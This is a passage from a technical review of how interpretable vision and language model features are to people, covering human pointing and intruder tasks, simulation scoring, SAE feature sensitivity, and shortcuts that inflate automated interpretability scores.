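The paper also calls these numbers Spearman correlations, which compare ranks, but they seem to be ordinary Pearson correlations. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short report by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same pointing experiment, gives the accuracy figures, which yield −0.48 only as a Pearson correlation. The rank correlation is about −0.55 or −0.75, depending on which of DINOv3 and CLIP ranks higher, and the two are practically tied. The data fit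 a moderate tradeoff at least as well as they fit no relationship.

### Focal features and broad categories

The locality of a model's features was the best predictor of its scores. Colin and colleagues measured locality with the Hoyer sparsity of the heatmaps, which is higher when fewer pixels carry the activation. It correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. When a feature is diffuse, people have to guess what several large regions have in common, instead of looking at one definite thing such as an eye or a patch of fur.

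Participants saw the heatmaps as part of the explanation, so locality might also help by making the explanation clearer, whatever the feature is. The lower chance level for focal features can't have caused the correlation, because it would have the opposite effect.

The other predictor was how well a model agreed with people about which things are broadly alike. In an odd-one-out test, people and models see three images and pick the one that differs most. A coarse version might use a buffalo, a spider and some grass, while a fine one might require telling two species of butterfly apart. Coarse agreement on the THINGS dataset correlated at 0.84 with localizability and 0.85 with plausibility. On a second dataset, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.60 and not significant. Fine agreement showed no clear relationship, and neither did a measure of whether models and people attend to the same parts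 of an image.

The case for coarse agreement is weaker than the case for locality. The 0.84 is again a Pearson correlation, and the rank correlation from the published figures is between 0.6 and 0.77, which is not significant for six models. Colin and colleagues also calculated 33 correlations between model properties and interpretability scores, and after a correction for that many tests, only the one between locality and plausibility would remain significant. They acknowledge that coarse agreement and locality may occur together, and six models are too few to separate them.

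An experiment on a single model gives better evidence that training can change interpretability. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) ran the pointing task on DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements of how similar images look. With the 119 people who remained after exclusions, DINOv2 scored 71.2, DINOv3 78.1 and the fine-tuned DINOv2 86.8. Fine-tuning also cut ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%, so in this case better interpretability did come with a loss of capability.

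The fine-tuning used fine-grained judgements, which had no predictive value across the six models. Those models agreed with people on 83% to 88% of such judgements, which may be too narrow a range to reveal a relationship, whereas the fine-tuned model reached 95.5%. Fine-tuning may also have helped by making features more local. On visual inspection, the fine-tuned model's features looked more confined to small areas and less dependent on the rest of the scene. Measuring locality before and after fine-tuning would be a simple check.

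### ViT-S against ViT-B

The study tests the effect of model size with only one pair of models, ViT-S (22 million parameters) and ViT-B (86 million). ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on localizability, but their plausibility scores were nearly equal (0.274 and 0.273).

For this to be a fair test of size, the two models must have had the same training. Colin and colleagues say only that the models came from the public timm library, but we can infer more from their accuracies. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained more than 50,000 vision transformers for *How to train your ViT?* and released them through timm, among other places. Their best ViT-S and ViT-B reached 79.0% and 79.8% when trained only on the usual 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and 80.5% and 84.0% after pretraining on the full collection of about 14 million images. The linear probes of Colin and colleagues reached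 78.2% and 78.9%, so both models probably learned from the same 1.28 million photographs.

Their recipes may still have differed in detail. Steiner and colleagues tried 28 combinations of data augmentation (randomly altering the training images) and regularization (techniques that discourage memorising), and found that the best combination varied a lot with model size. The most accurate versions at two different sizes are therefore likely to have different recipes.

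ViT-B's SAE also had twice as many directions. A bigger dictionary can divide broad features into narrower ones that may be easier to locate, so the gain could come from the dictionary instead of the network. But if both models had dictionaries of the same size, ViT-B's would be smaller relative to its layer. Training SAEs of both sizes on both models would show how much dictionary size matters.

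The 5.7-point gap holds up fairly well in the other checks, at 4.6 points with the HSIC heatmaps and 6.2 points with stable features only. However, the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks. ViT-B's lead was highly significant in a test that treats every click as independent, although each participant made dozens of them. In the study of the fine-tuned DINOv2, Colin and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between photographs. With about as many people per model, the 6.9-point gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant in that analysis. The 5.7-point gap might not be either.

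This comparison gives some support to the idea that larger models' features are easier to locate, but none to the idea that they are easier to name. It covers only one pair of networks at the small end of the range, and Colin and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist or reverse at larger sizes.

### More data, but also different objectives

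The foundation models learned from far more images than ViT-B but scored lower. If more data made features much easier to understand, at least one of them would probably have scored higher. But they also had different training objectives from ViT-B, and the fine-tuned DINOv2 suggests that the objective can matter a great deal. Its score rose by 15.6 points after fine-tuning, with no change in size or architecture, and that increase is larger than the gap between ViT-B and any foundation model.

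Colin and colleagues point out that the gap appears both in models trained with text and in models trained without it, so neither kind of training signal can be the sole cause. They attribute the gap to what the foundation models have in common, perhaps including features that work well but make little sense to people. These models also have the amount of training data in common, so it remains a possible cause.

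The DINO models show the opposite pattern. DINOv3 was trained at a larger scale than DINOv2 and scored higher in both studies. But its training objective also explicitly promotes local features, which could explain the improvement even without the extra data.

The choice of photographs may also favour the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained the SAEs on ImageNet, picked features that were important for predicting ImageNet labels, and took the reference and query images from ImageNet. ViT-S and ViT-B learned to predict those same labels, so their final layers should separate the categories in the photographs. As in the nine-model study, features for things that rarely appear in ImageNet were unlikely to be tested. Repeating the study with photographs from another source would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of photographs.

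Steiner and colleagues have released models that would allow a cleaner test. The models range from 5.8 million to 307 million parameters, and they trained each main size on both the usual ImageNet photographs and the full ImageNet collection. In one comparison, the networks made 300 passes through the smaller set or 30 through the larger one, which takes about the same computation. All of the models learned to predict labels, although the full collection has about 21 times as many classes. Running the pointing task on a few of them would measure the effects of size and data without also switching from labels to captions or to no labels.

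## Written explanations and units in language models

Researchers who study language models usually explain a unit in words instead of pictures. Someone writes a sentence about what activates the unit, and a person or another language model uses the sentence to predict the unit's activations on new text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit outputs one activation per token. An explanation such as "units of measurement" therefore implies a prediction for every token, such as a high activation on "kg" and a low one on "steel".

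### Simulation scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this three-step procedure and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

1. GPT-4 receives the text excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the excerpts were the top five out of 60,000, each 64 tokens long.
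2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation of every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If *a* is the true activation of a token, *s* the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* their averages over all the tokens, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²).

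Suppose the text is "2 kg of steel", the neuron's activations are 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the simulator predicts 4, 8, 0 and 0. The score is 0.87. Predictions of 0, 1, 0 and 0 would score 1, because correlation measures whether the pattern is right, regardless of scale.

The score also depends on the test text. Most neurons rarely activate, so a random sample of text contains few tokens that activate a given neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random excerpts and some of those that activate the neuron most strongly.

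A more direct test replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 if the output stays the same and 0 if the simulated activations preserve it no better than the neuron's average activation does. This test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

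Most neurons' explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) later reanalysed a sample of 400 neurons, whose average top-and-random score was 0.160.

Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, GPT-4's explanations were worse than the human ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that GPT-4 was also a worse simulator than people, and that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. That preference is some evidence that GPT-4's high-scoring explanations made sense to people.

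### Why larger models scored lower

Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger. Scores were also lower in later layers, and OpenAI suggested that larger models may do worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers; the smallest GPT-2 has 12 and GPT-2 XL has 48.

The fall in scores could come from the neurons, which in larger models may respond to more things at once or to things that are hard to put into words. It could also come from the method, because GPT-4 may miss patterns that a better explainer would find, or fail to apply a good explanation.

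There is evidence that explanation scores depend on both the method of explanation and the neurons being explained. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose when they used a more capable model to write the explanations, and when GPT-4 revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples. Scores also rose when they changed the activation function of the explained model, which alters the neurons themselves.

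They also searched for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. Starting from a random direction in layer 10, they alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to better match the simulated activations. The directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 can evidently write a good explanation when a suitable unit exists, but the comparison favours the directions because they were optimised for the same score.

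The trend therefore shows that this method explains larger models less well, but not how much harder their neurons would be for a person to understand. To measure that, people would have to predict the behaviour of neurons in small and large models from the same kind of examples.

The scores are also a poor measure of whether an explanation is exactly right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each of GPT-4's explanations as a claim that the neuron activates on all the texts that fit the explanation and on no others. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way the explanations imply, and found little or no such effect.

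### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tried to assess units separately from their explanations by leaving the explanations out. They call a unit interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it, even if the person cannot say what the texts have in common.

In one test, a person sees five short excerpts and tries to pick out the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the unit. Four might contain measurements such as "10 tons of wheat", while the fifth is about a dog out for a walk. Highlighting marks the tokens that activate the unit and, in the intruder, randomly chosen tokens. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

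Two researchers tested directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each SAE had about 32,000 directions, of which 32 could be active at a time. The researchers did the human ratings themselves, with 10 to 20 trials for most directions.

They found the intruder in 64% of trials on average over 105 directions. A third of the directions scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. With the correction for guessing used earlier for images, 64% becomes (64 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 55%.

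Paulo and Belrose also tested weaker activations. They sorted each direction's activating excerpts into ten groups by strength and took the four activating examples from one group at a time. Accuracy reached 78% for the strongest groups and was lower for the weakest, but still well above chance. The clearest directions scored over 75% even in the weakest group. In the vision experiments, however, accuracy fell sharply as soon as the query images were less extreme. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the intruder task's activating examples all come from the same level, while the vision participants had to apply what they learned from extreme images to more ordinary ones.

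People and language models mostly agreed about which directions were clear. The rank correlation between the human scores and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 0.83, although another comparison in the paper gives 0.75 for an unnamed language model. The two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 on 40 directions, with only three to five trials each.

The scores still depend heavily on the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller language model, found the intruder in only 27% of trials, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the human scores. Relying on it would make most of these directions seem close to meaningless. Removing the written explanation therefore removes the explainer's mistakes but not the judge's. When people and Claude disagreed about a direction, people usually found it clearer, so automated scores may understate how much people can understand.

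The highlighting could also reveal some answers. If a direction activates on neighbouring tokens or always on nouns, the random marks in the intruder may stand out even to someone who hasn't noticed what the other four excerpts share. Asking people to find the intruder with only the marks visible would measure how much the highlighting helps.

Paulo and Belrose then ran a version in which all five excerpts activate the direction, but one comes from a different level of activation. If a direction only detected whether one thing is present, excerpts from different levels would look alike and accuracy would be near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder in 51% of trials when it came from the weakest group and the other four from the strongest. In the reverse arrangement, it succeeded in about 13%. They conclude that most directions don't stand for a single thing that is either present or absent,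 so an explanation written from the strongest examples may not describe the weak ones.

They also built a cheaper test that doesn't use a language model as judge, the text counterpart of the Machine Interpretability Score for images. It uses a small text-comparison model to measure how similar excerpts are. Its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.42, rising to 0.78 after they trained the comparison model further on similar material.

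### Does a feature respond to everything it should?

Someone who looks only at the texts that activate a feature can't see which similar texts fail to activate it. Suppose the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly all mention watermelons. A person would call it a watermelon feature and do well on the intruder task, even if half of all mentions of watermelons didn't activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. They left written descriptions of the feature out of the prompt because, in early trials, the descriptions were sometimes too general and made the new texts less likely to activate it.

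The first test used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

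Low sensitivity could simply mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor examples. To check this, people compared 102 texts with a feature's real excerpts, without knowing where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Number of texts | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Real excerpts that activate the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the other excerpts |
| New texts that failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
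| New texts written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 failed texts was rated "unrelated". The four-point gap between the first two rows has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the new texts could be noticeably worse than real ones. But the check shows that most of the failures came from the features. At least one rater was also an author, although the raters couldn't see which kind of text they were judging.

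Sensitivity fell as the SAEs got wider, from averages of 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE on two language models, and it held after they controlled for how often features are active.

One likely cause is feature absorption. An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at a time. If it has one feature for mathematics and a more specific one for algebra, it can use one fewer feature on algebra text by leaving the general one inactive. The general feature then has gaps that readers are unlikely to guess from the excerpts that activate it most strongly. A wider SAE has room for more of the specific features that cause such gaps.

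The averages exclude features that were too rare to yield 15 excerpts and features that often stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened the excerpts. These exclusions removed 51% of the features sampled from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest ones. The remaining features are probably simpler and more common than the excluded ones, so the true decline could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

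Width affects other scores differently. Tian and colleagues cite benchmark results in which wider SAEs had more interpretable features. A wider SAE can therefore have features that are easier to interpret but less reliable at detecting what they seem to represent.

Average scores can also mislead because they usually give every feature the same weight, although a few features contribute disproportionately, as Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. In the SAEs they examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also less interpretable by automated measures. An SAE can therefore have a high average score even when the features that matter most to an explanation are unclear.

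### Rating descriptions on ordinary inputs

To catch descriptions that are too broad, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people whether an image contains what a neuron's description refers to, for neurons from two vision models. They then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The method would also work for text.

Asking three people about every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Random samples are cheaper, but if a neuron responds to lizards, a sample of 90 images may contain no lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP to guess which images contain the described thing, and sampled more heavily from images where the guess and the activation suggested a large effect on the correlation. They then weighted each answer to correct for the uneven sampling, and the resulting method cut the cost thirtyfold.

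The other problem was that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard and one worker checks each image, the workers would correctly mark about 43 of the lizard images and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. To correct for this, the researchers combined the workers' answers with a prior probability that the image shows the thing being looked for. Two yes answers raise a prior of 1% to only 31%, but raise a prior of 50% to 98%. Taking the prior for each image from SigLIP cut the number of answers needed by another factor of five.

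Together, the two savings reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 with ordinary sampling and averaging to $720 for the same accuracy. The $720 paid for two workers to rate 90 images for each of 1,000 descriptions. Rating every image would have cost about $600,000.

The table shows the average correlations for 100 random neurons from a late layer of each network. The researchers compared five methods of writing descriptions, with either a fixed prior of 1% or a prior from SigLIP.

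| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ViT-B/16, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.166 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.164 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations did best in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it fits a description to a neuron's whole range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA rely on large language models and mostly on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, which tends to make their descriptions too specific.

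Even the best correlations are low. A correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations. People can pick the right image about 80% of the time when choosing between extremes, yet a short description may still leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation comes from rater errors, and part from limiting each description to a single concept.

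The study compares methods, not networks, but its figures show that a ranking of networks would depend on the prior. The descriptions from all five methods fit ResNet-50 better than ViT-B/16 with the fixed prior, but those from three of the five fit ViT-B/16 better with the SigLIP prior.

### Answers hidden in the test data

Most evaluations of language models use no human raters. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two common automated tests that take less compute than simulation. In detection, a language model receives an explanation and an excerpt and decides whether any token in the excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the explanation.

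Chen found that simple rules can do very well on such tests without using the explanation. The website Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests for many SAE features, and Chen examined 500 random features from GPT-2 small. The activating excerpts were each 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle, because the software had cut the excerpt around it.

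A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating excerpts. The language models given the explanations scored 83.8% on the test. A rule that only counts the marks scored 96.9%, because the software had put more marks on the non-activating excerpts.

The stored results don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. When he instead placed the marks on non-activating excerpts at random, the middle-token rule dropped to 88.0% and no longer beat the language models significantly. The counting rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

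Simulation scoring has a similar weakness. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL, the five strongest excerpts always come first. Predicting an activation of 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 over Chen's 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 couldn't have used this order because it never saw it. The result shows how much the score depends on telling strong excerpts from random ones, which doesn't require knowing which token activates the neuron.

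It is less clear whether these shortcuts have led to wrong conclusions. Chen gave the same explanations to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, and compared its scores on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and on ordinary text cut at random points. The average fell from 0.478 on the excerpts to 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the two sets of scores ranked the 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two kinds of text also differed in length and composition, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. There is good evidence that the scores are too high, but little that they put features in the wrong order.

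Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and checking that shuffled explanations score badly. Jev passed both tests on the randomly cut text. It scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the best rule based on position scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the same explanations and text, so the choice of simulator alone can change a score substantially.

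These problems are worse when comparing models than when comparing features of one model, because a difference in how researchers prepared the excerpts would look like a difference in interpretability. Chen also cites work by Heap and colleagues in which automated metrics gave good scores to SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, so a high automated score doesn't show that the model being explained has learned anything.

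### Parameters, dictionary width and training data

"Size" can refer to the number of parameters in the language model, the number of directions in the SAE, or the amount of training data. These can have different effects, and there are more human ratings for some than for others.

Bills and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of parameters rose, but this trend is based on GPT-4's simulations. People helped to check that method, but those checks don't compare how well people understand small and large models. Paulo and Belrose's human ratings cover a single model with 135 million parameters. They also ran their automated tests on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which is almost 70 times larger, but reported only how well the tests agreed with each other.

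Researchers could isolate the effect of parameter count by giving people the intruder task on several Pythia models, which vary in size but were trained on the same text. They would still have to choose a width for each SAE, a problem that also affects the comparison of ViT-S and ViT-B.

The decline in sensitivity with dictionary width was measured automatically, and human raters checked one step. They confirmed that the new texts resembled the real excerpts, but Tian and colleagues don't report the ratings separately for narrow and wide SAEs.

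Training data is the least tested of the three. Several studies change the text used to test an explanation rather than the training data. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the output of models that represent medical texts as lists of numbers, using one collection of texts. Automated predictions from written descriptions of the SAE units still worked on collections that were not used to train the SAEs. This suggests that a description can hold beyond the texts it came from, but not that a model trained on more text has clearer units.

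The choice of test text can also affect the scores. Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of text collection and examples changed scores more than the type of SAE did. A fair comparison of models trained on different amounts of text would need to use the same test text for all of them, but that text could favour the models whose training data it most resembles, as ImageNet photographs may have favoured the supervised vision models.
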